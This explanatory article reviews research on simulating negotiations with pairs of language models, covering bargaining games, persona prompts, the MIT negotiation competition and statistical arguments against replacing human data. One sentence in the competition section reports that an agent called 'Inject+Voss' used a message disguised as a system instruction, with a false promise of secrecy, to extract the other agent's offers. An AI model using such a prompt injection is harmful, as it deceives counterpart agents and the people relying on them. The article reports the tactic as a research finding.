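# Can Conversations Between Two Language Models Replace Human Negotiation Data?

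## How negotiation is studied with people and with pairs of models

Negotiation research is the study of how parties with partly opposed interests reach an agreement or fail to. In much of this research, economists, psychologists and management scholars run experiments in which they pair people, give each person a role and some private information, and record the offers, the arguments and any deal. They treat the pair, called a dyad, as the unit of analysis rather than the person, because each bargainer's behaviour depends on the other's. In the past few years, researchers have also begun to study written negotiations between two large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Some of these researchers treat the transcripts as evidence about people. Others think this is unsound, and still others accept simulated negotiations only in combination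 with human ones.

### A sale with one price

The simplest negotiation is a sale in which only the price is open. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) uses a sale in which an object costs the seller 40 to make and the buyer would pay at most 60. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. The range from 40 to 60 is the bargaining zone, and any price inside it leaves both parties better off. A deal creates a surplus of 20, which is the two parties' combined gain, and the price determines how they divide it. At a price of 47, the seller gains 7 and the buyer gains 13. If a party walks away or time runs out, the negotiation ends in an impasse and neither gains anything.

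An impasse is sometimes the right result. If the buyer had valued the object at 35, no price would have suited both sides. A deal rate therefore means little without the number of pairs that had a bargaining zone.

Usually each side knows only its own limit, or reservation price, and has to guess the other's, and these guesses affect the outcome. In the experiments of *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations* (2016), negotiators who held several alternative offers rather than one underestimated both sides' reservation prices, demanded less and got worse deals. Price and impasse are also the standard measures outside the laboratory. *Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025) used both to study 26 million online negotiations.

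Haggling over one price is called distributive bargaining because it divides a fixed sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. When there are several issues to settle, the total can grow. Suppose an employer and a recruit must settle a salary and a starting date, and the recruit cares mostly about the date while the employer cares mostly about the salary. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, both do better than they would by meeting halfway on each. Researchers call this integrative bargaining, and it rewards finding out what the other side wants. A negotiation over several goods can still be distributive. In another game that Bianchi and colleagues ran, one player holds 25 Xs and 5 Ys, the other holds 5 Xs and 25 Ys, and each tries to maximise its total count. This game is distributive because there are 60 units whatever the players agree.

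### What people do in two standard games

The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to a single offer. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest one possible.

*More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) puts the average offer at 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, with an even split the most common choice. Responders almost always accept such offers, but their acceptance rate falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20 per cent. Someone who turns down 15 out of 100 gives up 15 to leave the proposer with nothing, and Güth and Kocher argue that noise, mistakes or confusion cannot account for this. In one experiment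 they describe, participants converged on equal shares even after practising over 100 rounds with changing partners. Offers also depend on context. When participants bought their roles at auction, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, hardly anyone split evenly and offers fell to around a third.

The alternating-offer game adds counteroffers and reduces the points players receive if they take longer to agree. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran a three-stage version at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Player 1 offers player 2 a share of 100 points. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes the next offer, and if player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes the last one. Each stage of delay multiplies player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4.

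Reasoning backwards from the last stage gives the prediction for purely self-interested players. In that stage, player 1 can keep practically everything because player 2's alternative is zero. In the second stage, that prospect is worth 60 to player 1, so player 2 must offer 60 and can keep 40. In the first stage, the prospect of that 40 is worth only 16 to player 2, so player 1 should open by offering 16, and player 2 should accept at once.

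In the 130 games between two people, every opening offer exceeded 16, and the average was 41.7. Player 1 still did better, averaging 51.4 points to Player 2's 38.0, but the gap was far smaller than the predicted 84 to 16. Eleven games (8.5 per cent) ended in impasse. Responders refused 15 opening offers, and in 11 of those cases their counteroffer would have given them less than the offer they had refused, even if accepted. For example, a responder who turns down 40 and then demands 70 would get only 28 after the discount for delay.

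Fu and colleagues took their rules from Ochs and Roth's *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989), which had found the same pattern decades earlier. Self-interest predicted little of the behavior in that study. First movers had an advantage regardless of what the theory predicted, and the refusals and counterproposals showed that the bargainers cared about something besides money. Ochs and Roth then found similar refusals in data from earlier experiments. Crawford explains in *Behavioural Economics* (2013) that, in theory, first movers profit because they can claim the value that delay would destroy, and that in a game with no final round their advantage disappears as the loss from delay approaches zero. People's first-mover advantage does not follow this theory closely.

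How fairly people bargain depends on the rules. *Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, reviews experiments in which delay costs a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage. In theory, the player with the lower cost should take nearly everything when moving first, and experienced players in that position largely did. They demanded less when quitting was allowed. In a game over 20 dollars, with delay costs of 10 cents for one player and 2 dollars for the other, experimenters gave some pairs the option to quit. Quitting left both players with nothing, so the threat of it should have made no difference, and the players with the higher cost quit in only 4 of 108 games. Yet by the third round of play, the top quarter of opening demands by low-cost first movers started at 70 per cent of the money, compared with 90 per cent where nobody could quit. A model standing in for people has to be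 tough or accommodating in the same situations they are, which is harder than being generous on average.

People also follow patterns in how they reach a deal. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found that bargainers in seven very different real-world settings favour offers halfway between the two most recent ones. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) tracked which information participants looked up before making an offer. Most looked only a little way ahead and did not reason back from the final round, so a taste for fairness does not fully explain why they departed from the game-theoretic prediction.

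Neither game lets the players talk. Free-form experiments do, and those that the economist Alvin Roth and coworkers ran around 1980 come closest in format to a negotiation between two models. As Crawford recounts them, participants at isolated terminals exchanged text messages and numerical proposals under a time limit to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a one per cent chance at a prize, typically 5 dollars for one player and 20 for the other. Nearly all pairs split the tickets evenly when players knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize often asked for more than half and got it. Between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree, although both players would have gained from a deal.

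### Inside a simulated dyad

A simulated dyad replaces both people with models and keeps the rest of the experiment. NegotiationArena, a platform built by Bianchi and colleagues, has the typical parts of such a setup, although its 2024 results come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, which newer models have since surpassed.

The researcher first writes a prompt for each model that sets out the rules, its role and its goal, which is to sell for as much as possible or buy for as little as possible. The researcher then adds the private values, putting the cost of 40 only in the seller's prompt and the value of 60 only in the buyer's. Models can misread even this little information, and in about a fifth of its sales games GPT-3.5 treated its cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get.

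A persona prompt may follow, describing the traits, priorities or background that the model should act out. Bianchi and colleagues told some copies of GPT-4 to fake desperation and others to be cunning and insulting. In their multi-turn version of the ultimatum game, a cunning second player won 82 per cent of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about the same as without the prompt because more games ended with both players getting nothing. Researchers who want to imitate particular people put personality profiles in the persona prompt instead. A matched simulation copies the scenario, roles and private values of an existing human experiment, and sometimes the participants' personality profiles too.

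The two models then take turns, while a controlling program passes messages between them and reads the moves out of each message. In NegotiationArena, each model writes its reasoning, its answer to the last offer, a message and a new proposal in separate labelled fields, and the program removes the reasoning before passing the rest to the other model. The basic actions are to submit an offer, accept or reject. Many designs also let a model walk away, but a NegotiationArena game ends only when a player accepts or the turns run out, which happens after ten turns in the sales game. Because the option to quit changed what people demanded, a simulation without it is a different experiment from one that has it.

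The number of turns can also determine whether a model shows the human habit of refusing unfair offers. In the classic ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted practically any positive offer, as the textbook prescribes. It sometimes named the game in its written reasoning, and Bianchi and colleagues suspected that it had memorised the rule from its training text. When they added one more turn, so that the roles switched, GPT-4 began to refuse low offers, and it did so more often the lower they were.

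The last setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. Near zero, a model almost always picks the most likely word, while at 1 it draws words according to its own probabilities. Repeated runs at a temperature of 1 don't necessarily vary as much as different people do. Fu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at that setting as a bargaining partner for human participants, and it opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 128 of 130 games. Offers from human proposers facing other people varied widely, and 27 of the 130 were even splits. The model also started every game with no memory of earlier rounds, while the people lowered their opening offers as they gained experience.

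### Two purposes, three kinds of fidelity

Researchers run these simulations for two reasons. Some want to know how AI negotiators behave, since companies already use them; Walmart, for example, has had chatbots negotiate terms with its suppliers. When GPT-4, as buyer, bargained the average price down to 41 and took 19 of the 20 units of surplus, that was a finding about GPT-4, which human data could not refute. Other researchers want to learn about people, and for them the same price is a prediction about human buyers that may be wrong. Only this second use is disputed. Its boldest form, substitution, replaces human pairs with simulated ones and makes no statistical correction. The more cautious alternative, calibration, uses a sample of human data to correct the estimates.

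Whether a simulation resembles people depends on what researchers compare. Outcome fidelity is how closely its deal rates, prices and payoffs match human ones. Process fidelity is how closely the offers, concessions, arguments and emotions in its dialogue match those of people. Researchers can check these against transcripts, such as a corpus of human disputes. Effect fidelity is whether changing a cause, such as a personality trait or an experimental condition, changes the simulation's behaviour as it changes people's.

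An invented example shows how a simulation can match people in some respects but not others. Suppose 100 human pairs bargain over the object with limits of 40 and 60. Ninety reach a deal, at an average price of 50, after several rounds of small concessions. When the experimenter tells sellers that a second buyer is waiting, the average rises to 54. Now suppose 100 simulated dyads also make 90 deals at an average of 50, but the sellers ask for 50 and the buyers agree immediately. The simulation matches the human outcomes but not the bargaining process. If telling the simulated sellers about a second buyer leaves the average at 50, the simulation also lacks effect fidelity, and a researcher studying competition would draw the wrong conclusion despite the matching baseline outcomes. Another model might average 45 without the second buyer and 49 with one, which would reproduce the effect of competition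 even though the prices are wrong.

Models can also resemble people only superficially in how they negotiate. In the sales game of Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to propose the midpoint of the last two offers, as people do. But when it played a buyer who valued the item at about ten times the seller's cost, it answered the seller's asking price with a higher offer in 41 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer. Bianchi and colleagues guess that GPT-4 equated negotiating with meeting in the middle, whether or not that helped.

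In the more recent Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 bargained with people, not with another model, so the data show only one half of a simulated pair. It accepted 83 per cent of opening offers below an even split, close to the 85 per cent that people accepted from other people. After refusing an offer, people offered the other side 27 points on average, while GPT-5.4 offered 58, more than half. In all 20 of its refusals in the basic human–AI condition, GPT-5.4's own counteroffer would have left it with fewer points than the offer it refused. The samples are small, with 20 refusals by the model and 15 by people, but the 31-point gap is wide.

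## The case for using pairs of models in place of people

Researchers who favour simulated dyads can accept results like the one from Osaka and still think the method worthwhile, because experiments on people also have serious faults. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) point out in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that negotiation theory advises people to do two things at once, such as pressing their own interests hard while showing real concern for the other side. Most people choose one or the other, so experimenters seldom observe the combination that the theory recommends.

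People also follow behavioural instructions imprecisely. If an experimenter asks two sellers to be fairly warm and fairly dominant, both may chat pleasantly, but one may give way on price while the other refuses to. A seller who has agreed to act warmly may also turn cold after the buyer's first insult, so the data on "warm sellers" will include a good deal of cold behaviour. Recruitment is expensive too, since every observation takes two people who are free at the same time. Researchers have mostly settled for comparing a few broad categories of behaviour, and their findings conflict. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one experiment in which warm communication hurt negotiators financially in distributive bargaining, and another in which displays of positive emotion closed more deals and won more concessions.

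### Setting warmth and dominance by number

As a remedy, Vaccaro and Curhan give AI agents personas with numerical settings, a method they call personality engineering. The settings are for warmth and dominance, two scales from the interpersonal circumplex, a map of social behaviour that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Warmth is how much a negotiator attends to the counterpart and cares about the relationship, and dominance is how hard the negotiator pushes for their own interests. The scales are independent, so an agent can be set to 90 out of 100 on both. The researcher varies the settings and records each side's gain, the joint gain and the counterpart's feelings about the negotiation.

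Proponents claim that pairs of models have four advantages over human participants. First, a researcher can adjust an agent's personality precisely, for example by raising its warmth from 50 to 60, then check the change by giving the agent a personality questionnaire or asking people to rate its messages. Second, agents can play a wider range of negotiators, including the very warm and very dominant kind that theorists admire but researchers rarely see in the laboratory. Third, agents are more consistent because they don't tire, take offence or carry resentment from one negotiation into the next. Finally, researchers can run thousands of negotiations in parallel and finish in hours instead of months.

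Holding an agent's warmth fixed isolates the effect of warmth, as a good experiment should, but it makes the agent less useful for learning about people. People cool towards a hostile counterpart, and a seller who never does so is unusual. Agents can also adopt a wider range of personas, but the personas people rarely adopt are the ones with the least human behaviour to check the agents against.

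Using pairs of models makes large experiments possible. For example, five levels of warmth and five of dominance combine into 25 personas. If any persona can play the seller and any can play the buyer, there are 25 × 25 = 625 pairings, and running each one 100 times takes 62,500 negotiations. The same experiment with people, using each participant once, would need 125,000 participants, all able to act out a persona on request.

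To find the effect of the seller's warmth, the researcher averages over everything else. Each of the five levels occurs in 125 kinds of dyad, or 12,500 negotiations, which is enough to detect small differences. Five levels can also show whether warmth helps up to a point and then hurts, which a comparison of only warm and cold sellers would miss. Because both sides vary, the researcher can test whether the effect of one party's persona depends on the other's. Interpersonal theory predicts that dominance invites submission, so two dominant bargainers might reach fewer deals than their separate tendencies would suggest. The researcher can check this by sorting the negotiations by the seller's and buyer's dominance, which gives 25 groups of 2,500. Vaccaro and Curhan also want to cross personas with the type of negotiation and the balance of power, which would increase the 625 kinds of dyad to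 2,500 with two versions of each.

Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge several limits. An agent may use warm language without having anything like the disposition that makes a person warm. The numbers may not mark equal steps, so a move from 60 to 70 could change behaviour more than a move from 70 to 80. In the worked example, an apparent peak at 50 might then reflect how the model interprets the number 50 and have nothing to do with warmth. Results may also change with the underlying model, so Vaccaro and Curhan call for replication across models and prompts. Most importantly, they do not endorse replacing people with agents. They describe negotiations between agents as "informative rather than interchangeable" with human ones, and recommend smaller human samples to find out where the two differ.

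### The MIT competition

The largest body of evidence on warmth and dominance in simulated pairs comes from a competition that Vaccaro, Curhan and three colleagues ran in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 278 people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers set the sampling temperature at 0.20 so that the agents would follow their prompts closely, and told the agents they could walk away.

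In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts covered several issues and left room for integrative bargaining. Every agent faced every other in both roles, which made 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per scenario and, with the preliminary round, 180,098 in all. A thousand chair negotiations cost about 90 cents at the token counts and prices that Vaccaro and colleagues list, so the 62,500 negotiations in the worked example would cost about 56 dollars.

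GPT-4.5 then scored each prompt for warmth and dominance from 0 to 100. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings largely agreed. Warm agents reached deals more often in all types of negotiation, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly in a questionnaire afterwards. In the two contract scenarios, warm agents also earned more points and created more joint value.

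Warm agents did better mostly because they avoided impasse. Roughly a third of the negotiations in the final ended without a deal, an outcome worth nothing in the chair sale and only 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contracts. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and warmth's effect on joint value disappeared. Dominant agents claimed more when they got a deal.

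MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that illustrate the pattern. An agent named "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and it claimed little value because other agents kept walking away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use whatever it learned to extract value, and it did well on deals, on its own gains and on its counterparts' ratings. Many entrants had expected ruthlessness to work. Entrants who competed in both rounds made their agents, on average, colder and more dominant for the second.

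The direction of these results largely agrees with what researchers know about people. Vaccaro and colleagues see them as confirming classic advice to combine relationship-building with assertiveness. The results also suggest a way to reconcile the two human experiments that seemed to conflict, since warmth could help close deals while lowering the warm party's share. The agreement is incomplete, though, because positive emotion also won concessions from people, whereas warm agents got less.

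Agreement with a theory is also weaker evidence than a match with human data. No human pairs bargained over the same chair or contracts under the same instructions, so the competition can't show that warmth affects people's deal rates by a similar amount. Entrants also chose how warm to make their prompts instead of being assigned a level at random, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. The later proposal to set both scales by design would fix this second problem.

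Vaccaro and colleagues made one direct comparison with people. They took transcripts from a separate experiment with human participants and had an AI agent read each one from the participant's point of view and rate the experience. Its ratings correlated with the participants' own at 0.576 across 228 cases, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. The researchers infer that the satisfaction patterns in their competition would probably appear among people. That inference is reasonable for ratings, but it doesn't establish whether people would walk away from a rude bargainer as readily as GPT-4o-mini did.

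In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan told Walsh that "AI negotiators are not just digital versions of human negotiators." Some winning tactics had no human counterpart. One agent, "Inject+Voss", was among the best at claiming value. In a message disguised as a system instruction, it asked the other agent to list its offers from first to last and promised that nobody would see the answer. The overall winner wrote out a long private analysis before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, which is more thorough preparation than people can sustain.

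### Validate, then simulate

Researchers who want to go further and treat simulated behaviour as human behaviour usually rely on an argument called "validate, then simulate". They repeat existing human experiments with a model, show that the results match, and then trust the model in related experiments that nobody has run on people. A negotiation researcher might match simulated pairs to recordings of human sales, then simulate a second buyer, or replace the students with simulated diplomats whom no laboratory could recruit.

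*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) criticises this argument but fairly describes how widely researchers apply it. Some change only a detail, such as the number of rounds in a game, while others hope to simulate elites, small minorities or people from the past. In one comparison that Hullman and colleagues describe, covering 70 survey experiments, the effects that models predicted correlated at about 0.85 with the effects in people. In another, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people, so a model's positive finding was weak evidence of an effect in people. Hullman and colleagues add that even a close match can't guarantee unbiased conclusions, because small errors may vary with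 the factor under study. On bargaining, Vaccaro and Curhan cite supply-chain experiments in which agents behaved broadly as people do but reached deals more often.

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025), which used GPT-4o, makes the most careful use of the argument so far. It begins with the danger of matching human data for the wrong reason. Suppose people who have 20 dollars to share with a stranger give away between 6 and 9. A model told to pick a random number between 6 and 9 will reproduce their behaviour perfectly, but will be useless when the sum is 5 dollars. A model told to be self-interested but fair may fit the first game equally well and has some chance of fitting the second. Distinguishing the two prompts requires data from a different game, because both can fit held-out data from the 20-dollar game.

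Their method therefore takes prompts from a theory of the behaviour, finds the mixture that best fits human data from one game, and tests that mixture on other games before using it where no human data exist. They started with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus for anyone who requests exactly one less than the other. A player who expects a request for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the requests indicate how many steps ahead people think. Manning and Horton wrote prompts for different depths of reasoning and weighted them to match fewer than 200 human choices. They also tried prompts that had no basis in theory and instead used historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types. Some of these matched human choices in one version of the game but not in others.

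Months after building their agents, Manning and Horton tested them on new games. They defined a population of 883,320 games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without special prompts. The ratio was 1.38 against the standard game-theoretic prediction and 1.48 against an established model of limited reasoning. Because the games were drawn at random, the result holds for the whole population, within ordinary statistical error.

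This is strong evidence that validation can carry over to new situations, but those situations were games with a single numerical choice and no conversation. In a negotiation, each message changes what the other side does next, and errors can build up. To get the same assurance for bargaining, researchers would have to define a population of scenarios that vary in features such as reservation prices, deadlines and the number of issues, then have human pairs negotiate a random sample.

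### Better prompts and tuned models

When simulated negotiations match human ones badly, defenders of the method argue that the set-up may be at fault and that researchers can correct it. In *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Jiang and Akçakır (2025) found that without instructions to cooperate, model pairs succeeded 50 to 60 per cent less often than people had in earlier studies. Explicit instructions brought them much closer to the human results. But nobody had to tell the people to cooperate. If a researcher wants to know how cooperative people will be in a new situation, telling the models to cooperate partly determines the answer in advance.

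A sounder approach is to derive the prompt from human behaviour. The newest evidence comes from *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which includes a bargaining game where three players trade chips worth different amounts to each player. One model read the records of 144 participants and scored each person from 0 to 10 on up to 20 features of their behaviour. A second model then played the game using those profiles. Na and colleagues selected the features that most improved the match with people in games with two or three types of chip, then tested their selection against 72 new participants in games with four types.

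The simulations were compared with people on the share of the possible gains from trade that each group achieved. A score of 0 means the simulation matched people only as well as random play would, and 100 means it matched them as well as one human sample matches another. Simulations with no profile scored 40.5, and the best general-purpose personas, drawn from existing libraries, scored 50.8. A profile with a single feature, the person's tendency to propose large packages of chips, scored 77.5, while a profile with every available feature scored only 53.1.

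It was hard to guess from theory which feature would work. How readily people accept profitable offers is a central question in research on the ultimatum game, but including this information about a person made the bargaining simulations worse. Profiles from one game also worked poorly in others. Those from the money-request game worsened predictions of how groups share costs for a common good, and profiles from the other games gave no clear benefit in bargaining.

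Na and colleagues found that the best profile raised the overall score in the money-request game from 12.2 to 73.5. Yet when they compared choices under each set of rules, the simulation with no profile predicted people better. The profiled model had the right mix of choices overall but tended to put them under the wrong rules. This error matters a great deal to researchers who use simulations to learn what happens when the rules change.

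The other repair is to train the model further on records of what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, give a reason to think ordinary assistants are a poor starting point. They tested open models on a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, measuring the probability each model gave to what each person did. The training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant made predictions of human behaviour worse in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family the decline grew with each generation, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. A newer assistant may therefore be a worse stand-in for a person, even if it negotiates better.

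Further training can also improve predictions. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model that researchers had tuned on part of the same collection, predicted people better on tasks outside its training, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Adding a participant's personal details to the prompt, such as age, education and questionnaire scores, had a much smaller effect, changing the accuracy of individual predictions by at most 0.02 in either direction. This is consistent with the success of the bargaining profiles, which helped simulated groups reproduce the spread of human results without predicting what any particular person would do.

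The evidence on tuning is thinner for negotiation dialogue. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied a board game in which seven players arrange alliances in private messages before they move. They tuned three models, of 8 to 24 billion parameters, on 18,420 human messages and compared the models' use of eight tactics with people's. All three moved closer to human players, especially in building rapport, paying compliments and apologising, but they still differed in how they offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts. The models wrote single replies and did not play the game, so the experiment can't show whether their alliances would have turned out as people's do. Li and colleagues also kept only messages from stages at which the player was gaining ground, which suits building a good negotiator. A model meant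 to represent people in general would also need messages from players who were losing.

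## The case against substitution

Few researchers test simulated participants as thoroughly as Manning and Horton did. Most check that the model reproduces a few published results, then trust it in a situation where no human data has been collected. Hullman and colleagues argue that this trust is unjustified, because a match in the cases checked puts no limit on the error in the next one. They accept simulation as a way to explore ideas, such as choosing which of several experiments to run on people, but object to using it to confirm a hypothesis and reporting the answer as a fact about human behaviour.

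People who can do one task can usually do similar ones. Anyone who can calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, can also calculate (7/5)x + 31. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) cites a model that could reliably do the first but not the second. Centaur, the model tuned on psychology experiments, has similar gaps. *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026), a magazine essay in Nautilus, reports that Centaur rated cutting off an elder's beard to shame him as morally equivalent to cutting it off to shave him. A negotiation can depend on an equally small difference, such as the one between "I can't pay more than 50" and "I'd rather not pay more than 50".

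Experiments on people also require extrapolation, as defenders of substitution can point out. Students stand in for managers, and many published findings fail to replicate, so the human benchmark is itself questionable, as Hullman and colleagues agree. But a student and a manager have far more in common with each other than either has with a language model, and a researcher who checks a model against students and then uses it to simulate managers has to extrapolate both from the model to people and from students to managers.

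Another answer is that models will improve. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal of producing data that researchers can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects", and treats it as achievable with further development. That is possible, but more capable models aren't automatically more human. According to Nautilus, language models that predicted the next word better also used to predict people's reading times better. The relationship reversed with the larger models that came after 2022, apparently because working memory limits people but not the models. People bargaining over five issues also lose track of earlier offers, so a model with perfect recall of the conversation could behave differently from them.

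### Two conditions for a valid replacement

Hullman and colleagues give two conditions under which a researcher could safely replace human answers with a model's. They take these from the economists Ludwig and colleagues, who treat the model as a black box, so the conditions apply however the model works inside.

One condition is that there is no training leakage, meaning that the study's scenarios do not overlap with the model's training text. A model trained on a scenario, and perhaps on its results, will probably do better on it than on a new one, so its score would overstate how well it will do elsewhere.

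The other condition is that the replacement leaves unchanged the averages that identify the quantity of interest. Most quantities that experimenters estimate come down to averages. The typical concession is the average concession. The effect of a counterpart's anger on concessions is the average concession to angry counterparts minus the average concession to calm ones. If Y is what people do, Ŷ is what the model does, and Z is 1 for an angry counterpart and 0 for a calm one, then a simulation gives the right effect when

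E[Ŷ | Z = 1] − E[Ŷ | Z = 0] = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0].

Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model has to reproduce the human measurement exactly in every case only if researchers want to use it for any question about any population. When researchers estimate a single effect, some errors cancel out. Hullman and colleagues describe a result by Perkowski showing that if the model's average error is the same in both conditions of an experiment, the difference between them is still correct. For example, a model that overstates every concession by 3 points would still estimate the effect of anger correctly, even though both averages would be 3 points too high. If the model misjudges some people more in one condition than in the other, the errors no longer cancel unless those differences happen to average out.

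Defenders could therefore rightly say that critics ask for more accuracy than any particular study needs, but they would still have to show that the simulation's error is the same in both conditions. That takes human data from both conditions, and a researcher who has enough of it can calculate the effect without a simulation. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that anyone who could be sure this requirement was met would no longer need the model. A small human sample may be enough to correct a simulation, but the simulation then no longer replaces human data.

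### How small errors change the answer

Suppose that people concede 10 points on average to a calm counterpart and 14 to an angry one, so anger gains the counterpart 4 points. A model errs by +1 with calm counterparts and by −1 with angry ones, which gives 11 and 13. If half the negotiations are of each kind, its average error is zero and its overall average of 12 is exactly right. Yet it puts the effect of anger at 2 points, half the true figure:

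estimated effect = true effect + (error with angry − error with calm) = 4 + (−1 − 1) = 2.

Ludwig and colleagues give the general rule that when the model supplies the outcome in a regression, the bias in the estimate equals the slope from regressing the model's errors on the variable under study. The overall size of the errors matters less than whether they rise or fall with that variable.

Running more simulations does not correct these errors. Suppose that concessions have a standard deviation of 5 points and the researcher simulates 10,000 dyads in each condition. The 95 per cent confidence interval will be narrow, from about 1.9 to 2.1, and will exclude the true value of 4. Such false precision is easy to obtain because simulated dyads are cheap, which is one of their main attractions. If the true effect were 1 point instead of 4, the same errors would reverse its sign, and the researcher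 would conclude that anger makes people concede less.

High accuracy does not prevent bias either. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, using artificial data on a task much simpler than bargaining. In their example, software gives each document a yes-or-no label, such as whether a post contains hate speech, and a researcher studies how the labels relate to other characteristics, such as the writer's age. Even with 90 per cent of the labels correct, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Hullman and colleagues put the bias in the estimate at roughly 30 per cent. Egami and colleagues explain that uncorrected labels are safe to use only if the errors are random and average zero at every value of the characteristics under study, which they rarely do.

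A simulation can also predict most negotiation outcomes correctly and still miss the effect of anger on the deal rate. In a hypothetical study, 90 of 100 calm human pairs and 70 of 100 angry pairs reach agreement. A simulation gets every calm pair right but turns 20 of the angry pairs' 30 impasses into deals. It has predicted 180 of 200 outcomes correctly, or 90 per cent, but its deal rate is the same for calm and angry pairs.

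These examples are invented, but there is evidence that real errors behave this way. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini, label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine different prompts, and then related the labels to stock returns. Changing only the model or the prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. A researcher without human labels could not tell which estimate to believe, and one who wanted a particular result could keep trying prompts until it appeared. In the two large comparisons with human experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss, models tended to exaggerate the effects they got right. When a model exaggerates an effect, its error differs between conditions and so does not cancel.

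Several comparisons have also found that models' answers vary less than people's. This distorts any result that researchers express in standard deviations, as psychologists often do. If anger raises concessions by 4 points and people's concessions have a standard deviation of 8, the effect is half a standard deviation. A model that reproduces the 4-point increase but has a standard deviation of 4 makes the effect look twice as large.

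Defenders can argue that simulations at least get the direction of an effect right, since the model in the first example did show that anger increases concessions. This is a reasonable defence if effects are large, but many effects in social science are small, and simulations produce significant results too often. Suppose that 10 of 100 hypotheses about bargaining are true. At the highest rates in the comparison covering 156 experiments, simulations would produce significant results for about 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and 75 of the 90 false ones. A hypothesis supported by a simulation would have about a 10 per cent chance of being true, no better than one picked at random. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some effects that were not significant in people may be real, and the original experiments may have been too small to detect them. Still, it suggests that researchers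 should not rely on a simulated effect merely because it is statistically significant, even when choosing what to test next.

### Scenarios the model has already seen

Leakage is easier to detect than correlated errors, at least in extreme cases. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of the official descriptions of 10,000 bills in the US Congress and asked it to complete them. It completed 344 word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore anything later than the date of the bill. Out of 10,000 financial headlines, it reproduced 60 exactly, and 73 after a similar instruction. Evidently a prompt can't remove what a model has memorized. A model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it, so failing to complete a text exactly doesn't rule out leakage.

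Negotiation researchers who use a published teaching exercise risk testing a model on material it was trained on. The instructions for each role, the table of points and the teacher's notes may be online, together with accounts of what students usually agree. A model trained on this material could reach the usual settlement because its training text described that settlement, and the match with human outcomes would not be evidence of how the model would handle a new exercise. The problem is more direct with a public corpus of negotiations, since the training text may include the transcripts that the researcher uses for comparison.

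Memorisation can also make a model behave less like people. GPT-4 followed the textbook solution to the ultimatum game, but its behaviour changed when the game had an extra turn. A researcher who tested only the standard game would have learned little about how GPT-4 bargains in even a slightly different one.

Researchers have seldom checked for any of this. Hullman and colleagues cite the review by Anthis and colleagues, which covered studies released through May 2025. Of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, only one tested the models' predictions on new scenarios against people's predictions.

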